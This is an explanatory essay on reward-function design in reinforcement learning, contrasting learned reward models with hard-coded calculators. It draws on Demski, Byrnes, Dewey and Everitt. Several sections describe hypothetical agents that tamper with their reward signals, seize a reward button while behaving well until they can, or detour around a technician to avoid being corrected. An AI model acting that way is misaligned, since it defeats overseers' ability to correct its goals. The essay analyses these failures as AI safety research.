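# Should a reinforcement learning agent learn its reward function or be given it?

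## What it means to learn a reward or to calculate it

Reinforcement learning is a form of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize its total reward, a numerical score. Engineers have used it to build programs that play chess and Go at a superhuman level, and AI companies use it to train language models. Every application needs a way to turn what happened into a number. Designers can write a rule that does this, train a network to imitate human judgments, or have a person score the program by pressing a button.

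A program that plans ahead must also work out what reward each course of action would bring. It can learn from experience to predict that reward, or its planner can run the reward function directly on the futures it simulates. AI safety researchers disagree about which approach is less dangerous, and about whether a handwritten reward function is any safer than a trained one.

### The basic vocabulary

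*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small simulated office that we can use to illustrate all the terms. A robot can step north, south, east or west. It picks up coffee when it reaches the coffee machine and earns a reward of one for bringing the coffee to the office. If it steps on a decoration along the way, the decoration breaks and the attempt ends with no reward.

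The agent is the program that controls the robot. The state is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next, which here means the robot's square and whether it has the coffee. The state must include the coffee because the robot is rewarded for reaching the office only if it has it. One step north is an action. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, such as "if you have no coffee, step towards the machine". Each step has its own reward, which is one when the robot delivers the coffee and zero otherwise.

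A robot that looked only at the next reward would have no reason to set off. It needs an estimate of how promising a state is, and the value function supplies this: it gives the total future reward to be had from a state, usually with later rewards counting for less. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length survey of the field, gives the condition that the best attainable value function $V^*$ satisfies, the Bellman equation:

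$$V^*(s) = \max_a \left[ R(s,a) + \gamma \, \mathbb{E}_{s'} V^*(s') \right]$$

The value of a state $s$ is the immediate reward $R(s,a)$ for the best action $a$, plus $\gamma$ times the average value of the states $s'$ to which that action may lead, where $\gamma$ is a discount factor between zero and one. If $\gamma = 0.9$ and a robot already has the coffee, the value of its state is 1 when it is one step from the office, 0.9 at two steps and 0.81 at three, even though only the last step earns a reward.

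An agent that does not know how the office works cannot solve this equation directly, but it can approach the solution by temporal-difference learning. After each step, it moves its estimate for the state it just left slightly towards the sum of the reward it received and the discounted estimate for the state it reached. Over many attempts, the value of the delivery spreads backwards, square by square, to the coffee machine and then to the squares before it.

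A world model is the agent's learned model of how the world responds to its actions. It might predict, for example, that a step east from the doorway leads into the corridor. If the agent strings such predictions together without moving, such as a route that takes the robot to the office with the coffee, it has produced an imagined rollout. A model-free agent learns its policy or its values directly from experience, so it may know that east is the right move from the doorway without having any prediction of where east leads. A model-based agent learns a world model and plans with it, so when somebody puts a vase in the corridor, it can work out a detour before moving. Murphy gives the usual reason for learning a model, which is that model-free methods may need a great many interactions with the environment, and interactions in the real world are expensive.

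The states in an imagined rollout never occurred, so the planner needs some way to assign rewards to them. In the usual account of model-based learning, including Murphy's, the agent learns the reward function $R(s,a)$ along with the rest of the model. But the standard formalism does not settle whether the reward arises in the agent or in the environment. In Murphy's opening diagram, the agent computes its rewards internally by comparing its state with its goal. A few pages later, in his definition of the Markov decision process (the usual mathematical model of such a task), the environment sends the reward as a signal. The difference matters little for most engineering purposes, but it was the point at issue in a 2021 discussion between two AI safety researchers.

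### The exchange between Demski and Byrnes

The discussion took place in the comments under Steven Byrnes's *My AGI Threat Model* (2021), a post about how artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI with abilities as broad as a person's, might come about and go wrong. Byrnes pictured a model-based agent whose world model, value function and planner all learn. A fourth component, the "reward function calculator", emits the rewards that train the value function. In a later post, *Reward Function Design*, he still expects brain-like AI to be a not-yet-invented variation on model-based reinforcement learning with an actor (the policy) and a critic (the value function).

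Almost anything could sit in the fourth box. It might check whether someone is pressing a button, or whether the program has printed the right answers to some maths problems, or it might pass camera and microphone data through a trained classifier. The value function works on different material, namely the concepts in the world model. A person can like or dislike the idea that the universe is infinite, although no pain detector or taste detector in the brain will ever respond to it. Conversely, some pattern in the senses might turn out to be rewarding to a person who has never conceived of it, and who therefore cannot want it or plan for it. From this Byrnes drew one of his two main worries, that the value function might differ from the reward function. (The other was that the reward function might differ from what people want.)

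Abram Demski, who works on the theory of rational agents, objected that the first worry conflated the value function with the reward function. The value function is meant to solve the Bellman equation for the given reward function and world model, not to equal the reward function. If an agent is rewarded for being high up, for example, the reward at the top of a slide is large but the value is small, because the agent will soon be at the bottom.

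Byrnes replied with an extreme case, in which the planner imagines very long rollouts and the value function grades each one as a whole. He suggested that such a value function should end up as a copy of the reward function. Demski disagreed, even for this case. If both functions are shown an imagined trip to buy and eat candy, the reward function returns a number for each moment, with a high one for the eating. The value function returns a single number for the whole plan, which has to account for the slump in energy afterwards, even if the rollout stops before the slump. Demski added that such a planner would hardly need a separate value function, because it could add up the rewards along the rollout, assuming it had access to the reward function.

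Byrnes addressed this assumption. He argued that an agent gets such access only by predicting what the reward function will do, which may be hard because the reward may depend on whether a human "will be pleased with what I've done". He proposed calling the part that predicts the reward a "reward function model" and keeping "value function" for the part that predicts the sum of the rewards. He also corrected his post to contrast the value function with that sum.

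Demski accepted this as a possible reading of his remark, but not the one he had meant. He thought the planner should have direct access to the reward function calculator, with no learned model in between. He wrote that learning the reward function "is asking for trouble", but he said the same of hard-coding it and, with a typed shrug, took the matter no further.

Demski called his view normative rather than predictive, which seems to mean that he was recommending a way to build such an agent, not forecasting how people will build one. His recommendation rests on the difference between calculating a reward and predicting it. When the planner runs the calculator on an imagined future, the result is the standard for judging the plan, so it doesn't have to match anything else. A reward function model predicts the signal that will arrive, and that prediction can be wrong. Similarly, a teacher's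 marking scheme determines an essay's mark, while a student can only guess it. The scheme may be bad, but it can't be mistaken about the mark. A planner that runs the calculator can still be wrong about what will happen, because its world model may err, but it can't also be wrong about the reward for the future it imagines. Demski took the idea from Daniel Dewey's work on "observation-utility agents", which score imagined futures with a utility function they hold. Dewey argued that such agents gain nothing from plans that merely corrupt a signal. Byrnes later replied that his own design had no automatic incentive to seek the signal for its own sake either, though he granted that it might develop one.

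### Two questions inside "learned or hard-coded"

Demski's warnings against hard-coding the reward and against learning it through a reward function model concern different choices. The first concerns where the reward calculator comes from, since a programmer can write it by hand or train it on human judgments. The second concerns how the planner gets the reward, which it can do by running the calculator or by learning to predict its output. A designer can therefore train the calculator on human judgments and still let the planner run it, or write it by hand and leave the agent to guess its output.

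The second combination is the normal one. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that an artificial agent cannot perceive reward in its surroundings, so someone must program the reward function, even for a robot in the real world. Yet programmers typically give the agent this function as a black box, so it can get the reward only for its current situation and has to discover the rest by exploring. Toro Icarte and colleagues see no good reason to hide the function from the agent. They propose writing it as a "reward machine", a small diagram of stages with rules for moving between them, and letting the learning algorithm read the diagram. The coffee task has two working stages. In the first, the agent receives no reward, and getting the coffee moves it to the second, where delivering the coffee earns a reward of one. An agent that can read this diagram can use the task's two-part structure from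 the outset and learn each part separately.

In experiments by Toro Icarte and colleagues, such agents learned from less experience and ended with better policies. A finite diagram cannot, however, represent a reward that depends on an unbounded count of the agent's visits to some place. Work on the idea continues, for example in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026). Their argument concerns speed of learning, not safety, but it shows that being hand-written and being accessible to the agent are separate properties of a reward function.

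Demski in effect asked for query access, the ability to run the calculator on any hypothetical situation as well as on those that occur. Besides a copy of the code, this requires a world model that represents imagined futures in a form the calculator accepts as input. For example, a planner that doesn't generate images can't use a calculator that reads camera images. If the calculator is a person pressing a button, the agent can't run it inside a rollout and has to predict the reward instead.

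Crossing the two questions gives four combinations:

| | The planner runs the calculator | The planner predicts what the calculator will output |
|---|---|---|
| Calculator written by hand | AlphaZero, which scores finished games in its search by the rules | MuZero, which learns to predict game scores and results |
| Calculator trained on human judgments | Search against a trained reward function, for example drafting many answers, scoring each and keeping the best | An agent that learns to predict human approval |

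*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) presented AlphaZero, a program that plays chess, shogi and Go. Before each move, AlphaZero plays out possible continuations in a search tree. Its designers supplied the rules of the game, which the search uses to work out the position after each imagined move, recognise when a game has ended, and score the result as minus one for a loss, zero for a draw or plus one for a win. AlphaZero doesn't need to learn its goal, because a checkmate in the search tree counts as a win by rule. But many continuations stop at an unfinished position, and for those a neural network estimates the expected outcome. So even AlphaZero, the clearest example of a planner that calculates its reward, relies on a learned value function to evaluate many positions.

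*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that plans in a similar way but without the rules inside its search. Instead, it learns to predict the reward, the value and the policy. Hand-written code still calculates the reward, such as the score in an Atari game or the result of a chess game, but only outside the search. When AlphaZero's search reached the end of a game, it took the score from the simulator, whereas MuZero uses its network's prediction there as well. MuZero could hardly apply a rule about checkmate inside its search, because the rule needs a board position and nothing in MuZero's training requires its internal states to hold enough information to reconstruct one.

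Some older chess programs partly fit the lower left cell. Silver and colleagues mention DeepChess, which trained a network on games by human experts to compare positions, then used it in a conventional search of the positions ahead. The fit is only partial because the network estimates how well a game is going, which is a value and not a reward. A clearer example is a program that drafts a hundred replies to a question and keeps the one that a trained reward function scores highest, because its search applies the learned reward directly and uses no other standard.

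In the lower right cell, a network learns from people what they approve of, and the agent learns to predict the network's output. Each step can fail separately, since the network may be wrong about what people approve of and the agent may mispredict the output. An agent that tries to predict whether a living person will press the button is closest to this cell, but it doesn't fit exactly, because its reward comes from a person rather than a program that someone wrote or trained.

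The table doesn't cover policy-gradient methods, which companies mostly use when they train language models by reinforcement learning. In these methods, the model writes an answer, a scoring procedure returns a number, and the algorithm adjusts the model's parameters directly to make high-scoring answers more likely. No planner calculates the score of an imagined answer, and the model doesn't have to predict the score either. Some versions also train a critic that predicts future reward, but Murphy describes the critic as a way to make the training signal less noisy, not to choose between plans. Experiments on language models trained this way therefore bear only indirectly on whether a planner should calculate its reward or predict it. However, a company may later use the same trained reward function to pick the best of the model's drafts, and this second use does belong in the table.

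### Two meanings of "reward model"

The literature uses the term "reward model" in two senses that are easy to confuse. In model-based reinforcement learning, it is part of the agent's model of the world. Schrittwieser and colleagues, for example, divide a model of the environment into one component that predicts the next state and another that predicts the expected reward. Byrnes called this second component a reward function model. In work on language models, a "reward model" is the network that provides the reward, so it is a reward function calculator, usually one that engineers have trained on human judgments.

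Murphy's survey uses the term "reward models" in both senses. Early on, he writes that the agent typically does not know the reward models and may try to learn them by exploring. In his chapter on language models, reward models provide the reward, and one heading is about learning them from human feedback.

The two meanings differ in how further learning affects a mistake. If a reward function model is wrong, the agent receives a different reward from the one it expected, and the next round of learning can correct the model. But a trained reward function supplies the reward itself, so if it is wrong, the agent learns from the wrong reward, and the better it learns, the more closely its behaviour will follow the error.

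## The case for letting the agent run the reward calculation itself

Abram Demski recommended giving the planner direct access to the reward function calculator, drawing on an argument that Daniel Dewey had made ten years earlier in *Learning What to Value* (2011). Dewey started from the mathematician I. J. Good's prediction that a sufficiently intelligent machine would improve itself repeatedly. How well human values fared after that would depend on the machine's goals, so Dewey asked what goals reinforcement learning could give it. He answered that a reinforcement learner has only one final goal, to maximize the reward it expects to receive.

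A learner that maximizes reward has a reason to do what people want while they control the reward. But their wishes matter to it only as a means to reward, and Dewey thought this arrangement would stop working once the learner was at least as intelligent as a person. (Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, rejects the premise because he doubts that training an agent on rewards makes it pursue them.) Dewey proposed changing what the agent maximizes.

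### Dewey's two agents

Dewey compared agents by the rule that each uses to choose its next action. With the notation slightly simplified, a reward maximizer chooses its action $a_k$ at step $k$ as follows:

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{h} P(h \mid h_{<k}, a)\,\left(r_k + r_{k+1} + \dots + r_m\right)$$

Here $h$ is a complete history, which lists every action and observation up to the final step $m$, and $h_{<k}$ is the part that has already happened. $P$ is the agent's estimate of a history's probability, given the past and the action under consideration, and $r_k, \dots, r_m$ are the rewards in that history from the present step onwards. The agent adds up the rewards in each possible future, weights each total by the probability of that future, and takes the action with the highest expected total.

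An observation-utility agent chooses like this:

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{h} P(h \mid h_{<k}, a)\,U(h)$$

Both agents compare the same actions, consider the same futures and use the same probabilities, and their rules differ only in the last term. The reward maximizer's rewards are part of the history, so it has to predict them as it predicts its other observations. The utility maximizer applies its utility function $U$ to the history from outside, so no event in an imagined future can change how it scores that future. If it imagines someone rewriting its utility function at step five, it still scores that future with the function it has now.

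The change also affects which goals the agent can have. A reward maximizer ignores everything in a history except the rewards, so it is indifferent between two futures with equal reward. Dewey objected that reinforcement learning therefore cannot express any final goal other than maximizing reward. A utility function, by contrast, can depend on any action or observation in the history.

If a designer makes the utility function depend on the rewards alone, by setting $U(h) = r_k + \dots + r_m$, the two formulas become identical and the observation-utility agent has an incentive to corrupt its reward signal. A utility function therefore protects against this only if it scores something other than the signal. In the planner Demski had in mind, $U$ would run the reward function calculator on each step of the imagined future and add up the results. Dewey did not expect designers to know the right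 utility function from the start, and he went on to propose value learners, which are uncertain about the utility function and learn about it from evidence.

### The diamond box

A small example shows how much depends on the last term. A robot has ten steps in which to act. Next to it is a box, the reward function calculator, which pays 1 for every step on which there is a diamond in the goal area. The robot is considering two plans. In plan A, it delivers the diamond at step 3, and the box pays 1 on each of the eight steps from then on. In plan B, it leaves the diamond where it is and rewrites the box at step 3, so that the box pays 100 per step no matter what. Three robots with equally good knowledge of how the world works might score the plans as follows:

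| How the robot scores a plan | Plan A | Plan B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| It predicts what the box will pay | 8 | 800 | B |
| It runs the present box on the imagined future | 8 | 0 | A |
| It has learned that diamonds in the goal area earn 1 | 8 | 0 | A |

The robot that predicts the rewards does so correctly. If it carries out plan B, the box really will give a reward of 800, and its forecast is more accurate than one that ignored the rewriting. But an accurate forecast of the rewards is a bad guide to what the designers wanted.

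The robot that runs the present box may predict just as well that the rewritten box would give a reward of 800. But its planner uses the unmodified box to evaluate the future under plan B. No diamond is in the goal area on any of the ten steps, so the calculated reward is zero. The robot therefore rejects the plan, even without a rule against tampering or the ability to predict every way a box could be rewritten.

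The robot that has learned to associate reward with diamonds also picks plan A, although it has no access to the box, but its choice is less secure. Nobody has tampered with the box so far, so it has output 1 exactly when there was a diamond in the goal area. This experience fits two hypotheses equally well, that the reward is whatever the box outputs and that the reward is 1 for a diamond in the goal area. They make different predictions only if the box changes, which the robot has never seen happen. Which one it learns therefore depends on how its learning algorithm generalizes, not on the data. If the robot ever came across a rewritten box, the new data would count against the diamond hypothesis, because the robot would have received reward without a diamond.

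Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, compare the choice to the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which gives anyone who enters it whatever experiences they like while they float in a tank. An agent that wants reward would enter, but one whose utility depends on the state of the world would not, because it can tell beforehand that the things it values won't happen in the tank.

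### Use, mention and the easy problem of wireheading

Demski compares the difference between the two agents to the philosophical distinction between using a word and mentioning it. Someone who says that Paris is crowded uses the word "Paris" to talk about the city, while someone who says that "Paris" has five letters mentions the word itself. In Demski's comparison, a reinforcement learner maximizes "the function in the utility module", which means whatever function is in that location, and the agent can change what is there. An observation-utility agent maximizes the function itself, so it judges its present plans by its current function even if somebody later puts a different one in the module.

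A car dealer could set a sales target either way. An employee whose target is the figure in the sales spreadsheet can reach it by typing in a larger number. That wouldn't help an employee whose target is to sell cars, even if the manager normally checks the spreadsheet to see how many they have sold.

In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, Demski (2018) uses the term "easy problem of wireheading" for a reinforcement learner's incentive to hack whatever system supplies its rewards. Observation-utility agents avoid this problem because they assess plans with their current utility function and don't try to predict its later output. The problem is easy in the sense that this solution is available once the designers have a function to put in the agent. Demski uses "hard problem" for cases in which they have no such function, for example because the agent is supposed to satisfy a person whom it could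 manipulate.

Designers might try to keep the reinforcement learner and guard the reward instead. In *Robust Delegation*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Demski and Scott Garrabrant consider several ways of doing so. They begin with AIXI, a theoretical agent that learns to maximize a reward signal, and suppose that people press a button when it does something they like. AIXI would use its intelligence to take control of the button, and it might behave as intended until it could. The designers could then replace the button with a box inside the agent that is intelligent enough to work out what rewards people would want to give and that punishes any attempt to modify it. Demski and Garrabrant argue that an agent that understood its situation would still be motivated to take control, because the box couldn't punish the agent after being replaced.

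Demski points out another weakness of punishment in *Stable Pointers to Value II*. The designers don't know in advance everything they would need to punish, and the agent gets smarter while its reward circuit stays the same. After so many failed patches, Demski and Garrabrant find it striking that switching to an observation-utility agent makes the problem vanish. The switch removes the agent's motive to tamper with its reward, but the agent could still damage its utility function by accident, and the designers still have to specify that function.

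### The objection that both agents maximize reward

Some early readers thought that Dewey's distinction between reward maximizers and observation-utility agents made no real difference. In April 2011, Tyler (2011) shared a draft of the paper in an online discussion group, where Curt Welch complained that Dewey had written a whole paper about reinforcement learning machines without mentioning reinforcement learning. (The published version names it in the abstract.) Welch agreed with Dewey that reward maximizers would end up wireheading, but he thought observation-utility agents would too. An observation-utility agent needs hardware that calculates expected utility, so we can regard it as two machines, one that does the calculating and another that picks actions to maximize the calculator's output. The second machine looks like a reward maximizer, with the calculator's output as its reward.

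Dewey replied that a reward maximizer acts to bring about a world in which it receives high rewards, while an observation-utility agent acts to bring about a world that scores highly on its utility function $U$. This is not the same as a world in which the agent *assigns* a high utility to what it sees. To show that such an agent would alter $U$, Welch would have to explain how the alteration leads to a world that scores highly on the unaltered $U$. It usually doesn't, unless $U$ places a value on self-alteration.

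The diamond box shows where Welch's argument goes wrong. His action-picking machine does choose the plan with the highest output, but it compares the 8 and the 0 that the calculator produced during planning. Rewriting the box at step 3 can't change these numbers, because the robot worked them out before it moved. The machine would have a reason to rewrite the box only if it also had the goal of making the calculator produce high numbers later, and Dewey's formula contains no such goal. Welch's worry is still reasonable if the builders train the action-picking part on the calculator's later outputs, because that might unintentionally give the machine this goal.

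Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist, put a similar objection in mathematical form. He set the reward at the final step equal to the expected utility of the whole history and all earlier rewards to zero. A reward maximizer with these rewards makes exactly the same choices as the observation-utility agent, so any bad behaviour that Dewey attributes to reward maximizers in general should also occur in the observation-utility agent. Dewey answered that rewards, as he had defined them, are observations that come from the environment, and nobody can make an observation equal the expected utility by definition. An engineer could build a device that sends the agent these rewards, but the device would be part of the world. Its signal would match the utility only as long as nobody interfered with it, and the agent would have a motive to interfere.

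This dispute is partly about words. Demski and Garrabrant note that some authors count observation-utility agents as a kind of reinforcement learner, and Dewey's argument is compatible with that usage. The important question is whether the agent scores a future by the signal it would receive there or by a function it applies now.

Tyler raised a different problem, which he called "fake utility". He asked how designers could get a machine to maximize temperature rather than its perception of temperature. Dewey acknowledged in the same discussion that his account of wireheading had not been convincing and needed work. Tyler's problem remains for any agent that runs its calculator on sensor data, because the agent can tamper with the calculator's inputs instead of the calculator itself, for instance by holding a picture of a diamond in front of the camera.

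### Current-reward-function optimization

Dewey's argument was informal about how an agent should think about a future in which its utility function has changed. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues treat this question precisely in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a revision of a 2019 paper. They use the name "current-reward-function optimization" for the general method of having an agent evaluate simulated futures with its current reward function. They trace the method to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who used it in his design for "Gödel machines", programs that can rewrite any part of their own code, including their reward function.

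Everitt and colleagues give examples of the problem this is meant to solve. Some versions of Super Mario have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making the right sequence of moves, and a capable agent could use it to set its own score. In a 1954 experiment, researchers placed electrodes in the reward centres of rats' brains, and the rats pressed the button that activated the electrodes until they forgot to eat and sleep.

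The usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning treats the reward function as fixed, so it can't describe these cases. Everitt and colleagues therefore add a parameter $\Theta_t$ for the reward function in force at time $t$, for example the code then running on the computer that issues the rewards. Both the agent and the user may be able to change it. In state $S_t$ the agent receives the reward $R(S_t; \Theta_t)$, which can differ from the reward the designers intended.

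A standard agent that has reached step $k$ tries to maximize

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_t),$$

while an agent that optimizes its current reward function tries to maximize

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_k).$$

Only the subscript on $\Theta$ has changed, from $t$ to $k$. In the diamond example, if the robot rewrites the box at step 3, $\Theta_t$ becomes "100 per step" and the standard agent counts its reward at that rate. $\Theta_k$ is the box as it was when the robot made its plan, so rewriting the box adds nothing to the sum.

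The pseudo-code from Everitt and colleagues also shows the difference. The standard agent's predictive model outputs future rewards, and the planner adds them up. In the simplest agent that optimizes its current reward function, the predictive model outputs only future states, and the planner runs the current reward function on each of them. In the terms of Demski and Byrnes's exchange, the standard agent uses a reward function model and the other agent has query access to the calculator.

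Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to find out which agents have a motive to tamper. In these diagrams, squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the rewards it is trying to maximize and circles for everything else, with solid arrows running from causes to effects. An agent has an instrumental goal to bring about an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase its reward. So the agent can have such a goal for a circle only if the circle lies on a path of arrows from one of its decisions to one of its rewards. A path doesn't prove that the agent has the goal, because the influence along it could be zero.

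For the standard agent, such a path runs from the first action to the next reward function to the next reward, so the agent may have an instrumental goal to tamper. (It has none if the reward function already gives every state the maximum reward.) When the agent scores futures with its current reward function, the arrow from later reward functions to the rewards disappears. The current function still affects the rewards, but the agent can't influence it because it was in place before the agent chose its action.

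A later reward function might still influence the rewards indirectly. Everitt and colleagues need up to three assumptions to rule out unwanted influences of this kind. The reward function must be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents could read the function, the agent might rewrite it to convince them that it was willing to cooperate. The function must also be uninformative about how the world works. Otherwise, the agent might modify it to learn something useful from the user's reaction. Finally, the rewards must depend only on the state of the world, not on which reward function is in force. An agent rewarded for having a different reward function would want to change the one it has.

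Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions often won't hold completely, and recommend judging each case separately. They still prefer this approach to isolating or encrypting the reward process, because they expect a sufficiently capable agent to find a way around most defences. But like Dewey, they don't say how to specify a good reward function. If the diamond box rewards glass by mistake, a robot that runs it on every imagined future will bring glass and have no incentive to fix the box.

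### Resistance to correction

One indirect influence remains under all three assumptions. The agent's reward function tomorrow determines what it will do tomorrow, which affects how well things go by the standard it has today. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that agents will therefore try to preserve their reward functions. This helps when an accident or an intruder might change the reward function, but it also gives the agent a reason to stop its designers from correcting their own mistakes. Researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets people correct it.

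Suppose the designers have made such a mistake, and the box gives a reward of 1 for each step a rock is in the goal area and nothing for a diamond. The direct route to the goal area leads past a technician, who will correct the box as soon as the robot comes by. The robot could deliver a rock at step 4 by this route, or at step 6 by a detour around the technician.

Everitt and colleagues distinguish two ways of planning in such a situation. In one, which they call "TI-considering", the agent takes into account that a changed reward function will change its later behaviour. TI stands for time inconsistency, the tendency to later undo what one worked for earlier. A TI-considering robot predicts that if it passes the technician, it will pursue diamonds from then on and never deliver the rock. The direct route is therefore worth 0 by its current reward function, while the detour is worth 5 because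 the rock will be in the goal area for the last five steps. So the robot avoids the technician.

A "TI-ignoring" agent plans as if it would keep pursuing its current goal even if its reward function changed. It values the direct route at 7 and the detour at 5, because it expects to deliver the rock either way. It takes the direct route, the technician corrects the box, and from the next step on the robot plans for diamonds. The correction was possible because the agent wrongly expected to deliver the rock. The idea of a TI-ignoring agent comes from work by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong on agents that people can safely interrupt.

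Everitt and colleagues show the same pattern in a small grid world. The agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area, and the reward function starts out favouring rocks, although the designers want diamonds. The agent can change the reward function by stepping on certain squares, and a user corrects the function if the agent walks past. A standard agent does best by changing the function to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collecting everything. A TI-considering agent avoids both the user and the special squares, and gathers rocks. A TI-ignoring agent also leaves the special squares alone but doesn't avoid the user, so it ends up gathering diamonds as intended. Everitt and colleagues derived these behaviours for agents that plan perfectly, and they call tests with practical learning algorithms an important next step.

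The TI-ignoring agent does well in this grid partly because of the layout. It has no incentive to avoid the user or seek the user out, so it would have kept collecting rocks if the user had been standing in a corner. It also has no incentive to protect its reward function. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the choice between the two designs depends on whether it matters more that the agent guards this function against accidents or that the user can change it.

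Earlier work emphasized the risk that an agent would change its goal by accident. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) asked whether an agent able to change its own code would want to give itself an easier goal. They concluded that this ability is harmless only if the agent foresees the consequences of modifying itself and judges them by its current utility function. A TI-considering agent does both. An agent that overlooks the consequences may change its goal inadvertently. Overlooking them seems like a defect when the goal is right, but it is useful when the goal is wrong and a person is trying to change it.

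Designers may not always make this choice deliberately. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that it can follow from the learning algorithm. Some variants of SARSA, a standard method that learns the value of actions from what the agent actually does next, may naturally be TI-considering, because their value estimates reflect any change that a correction makes to the agent's later behaviour. Q-learning, another standard method, assumes that the agent will take the best available action next, whatever it really does, and so may naturally be TI-ignoring.

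### How training uses the reward

All of these results require an agent that can apply its reward function to imagined futures. In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) say the method is for model-based agents and is easiest to implement when the agent knows the reward function. Designers often have the code for this function, but as Toro Icarte and colleagues pointed out, they usually show the agent only the rewards it produces for situations that occur.

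This puts an agent with an explicit reward function in the same position as the robot that had to guess why the box was giving reward. Two reward functions that agree on every situation in training produce the same numbers, and therefore the same adjustments to the agent. The designers can read in the code that the reward is for diamonds, but the trained agent may have learned that goal, the goal of making the box give reward, or another goal that coincided with both in training.

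AI safety researchers have suggested several ways to use more of the information in the reward function's code. Engineers could put a copy of the function inside the network, so that the network can query it on any input during training. If the function is smooth, they could also let the network query how small changes to the input would affect the reward. They could try to find the part of a trained network that represents the reward and force it to match the real function. Or they could give a language model a description of the reward function, in words or code, and train it to work out the best actions from the description.

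None of this guarantees that the network will use the true function to choose its actions. A network with a built-in copy of the reward code can learn to ignore it if a simpler rule of thumb gets as much reward in training. A planner that always runs the code would more reliably base its choices on the function. One suggestion is to train a system like MuZero but replace its learned reward predictions with the actual reward function. The engineers would then have to make sure that the system's predicted states include the information the code needs, such as the position of the diamond.

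## The case against fixing the reward by hand

A planner that uses its reward function to score every future it simulates has no incentive to tamper with the function, but it will pursue the function's mistakes along with everything else in it. This can cause harm in four ways. Small errors can grow as the agent optimizes harder. The code may fail to specify what people care about. The agent may feed the function false inputs. And a search through many plans tends to find those the function overrates. Some of these problems also affect trained reward functions, so they aren't all reasons to train the function instead.

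### How small errors grow

Designers who can't write down exactly what they want usually reward a proxy, something measurable that normally correlates with it. According to Goodhart's law, such a correlation tends to break down once people use it to control something. In *Robust Delegation*, Demski and Garrabrant distinguish four ways this happens.

Regressional Goodhart occurs because the proxy matches the goal imperfectly. A basketball coach who picks players by height alone will get a team that is worse than its height suggests. Picking the highest measurements also picks the errors that made them high. If candidates' true quality is normally distributed with mean zero and variance one, and each measurement is equally likely to be ten too high or ten too low, a candidate who measures 9.5 almost certainly has a true quality of −0.5, because 19.5 is practically impossible. By the same reasoning,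 one who measures −8 has a true quality of 2. A naive selector therefore takes the worse candidate, which a selector who allows for the noise would avoid. This Bayesian correction works only if the selector's assumptions about the noise are roughly right, and in many real problems nobody can compute it.

In causal Goodhart, the proxy is correlated with the goal but doesn't cause it, so raising the proxy doesn't help. People carry umbrellas when it rains, but carrying an umbrella won't make it rain. In extremal Goodhart, the proxy works within the ordinary range and fails outside it. If a robot gardener is rewarded for each litre of water it uses, its plants will do better at first and then drown. Adversarial Goodhart involves intelligent manipulation of the proxy, as when students study the marking scheme instead of the subject. Demski and Garrabrant argue that this doesn't require an outside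 enemy, because any sufficiently rich space of options contains some that act as adversaries, and a powerful search may find them.

They expect the four kinds to appear at roughly increasing levels of optimization, in the order regressional, causal, extremal and adversarial. A reward function that passes every test with a weak agent may therefore fail with a stronger one, perhaps with little warning.

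Even a slight error in the reward function can lead to the worst possible behaviour. *Reward Learning*, a set of Stanford lecture notes (Van Roy, 2025), gives an example with three states. In the "common state", the agent receives no reward, and each attempt to leave succeeds only with a small probability $\epsilon$. When it succeeds, it reaches the "instrumental goal", where its reward is $-1$ per step. From there it can either stay or move to the "terminal goal", which gives a large reward $M$ and sends it back to the common state. The designers want the highest possible average reward per step.

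Suppose $M = 20$ and $\epsilon = 1/100$. An agent that always moves on spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, then one step at each goal, so it earns an average of 19 every 102 steps. Suppose the designers use a proxy reward that is correct except at the instrumental goal, where it gives $M/20$, or 1, instead of −1. They may have wanted to reward the agent for getting that far.

| Policy | True reward per step | Proxy reward per step |
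|---|---|---|
| Always move on | 19/102, about 0.19 | 21/102, about 0.21 |
| Stay at the instrumental goal | −1 | 1 |

An agent that maximizes the proxy will go to the instrumental goal and stay there forever. Its true average reward is −1, the lowest any policy can get.

The result depends on how long the agent has to wait. With an average wait of 15 steps instead of 100, a full round would take 17 steps and earn 21/17 of proxy reward per step, or about 1.24, so the agent would move on as intended. With this proxy, the agent stops moving on as intended when the average wait exceeds 19 steps, although the reward function is equally wrong for shorter waits.

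*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025), the paper behind the lecture, proves a more general result for the three-state example. The result covers proxies that mix the true reward with the value function, which is high at the instrumental goal because of what comes next. However small the value function's share, the agent gets stuck if $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ is small enough. With a share of one tenth, an $M$ above 900 and an average wait of more than 30 steps are enough.

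They haven't proved this for complex environments, but they suggest two warning signs: the agent can rarely return to the states with high rewards, and it can easily return to states that are valuable only as a step towards them. In one of their hypothetical cases, an AI therapist has people with obsessive compulsive disorder practise resisting a compulsion, for a minute at first and then for longer. If the therapist earns reward for each short success, it may never move on to longer exercises, because a cured patient leaves and brings in no more reward.

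Programmers often create this problem by deliberately rewarding intermediate steps to make learning faster. Work from 1999 by Andrew Ng and others, cited by Marklund and colleagues, offers a partial remedy by showing how to add such rewards without changing which policies are best. But this helps only if the designers know which rewards are means and which are ends.

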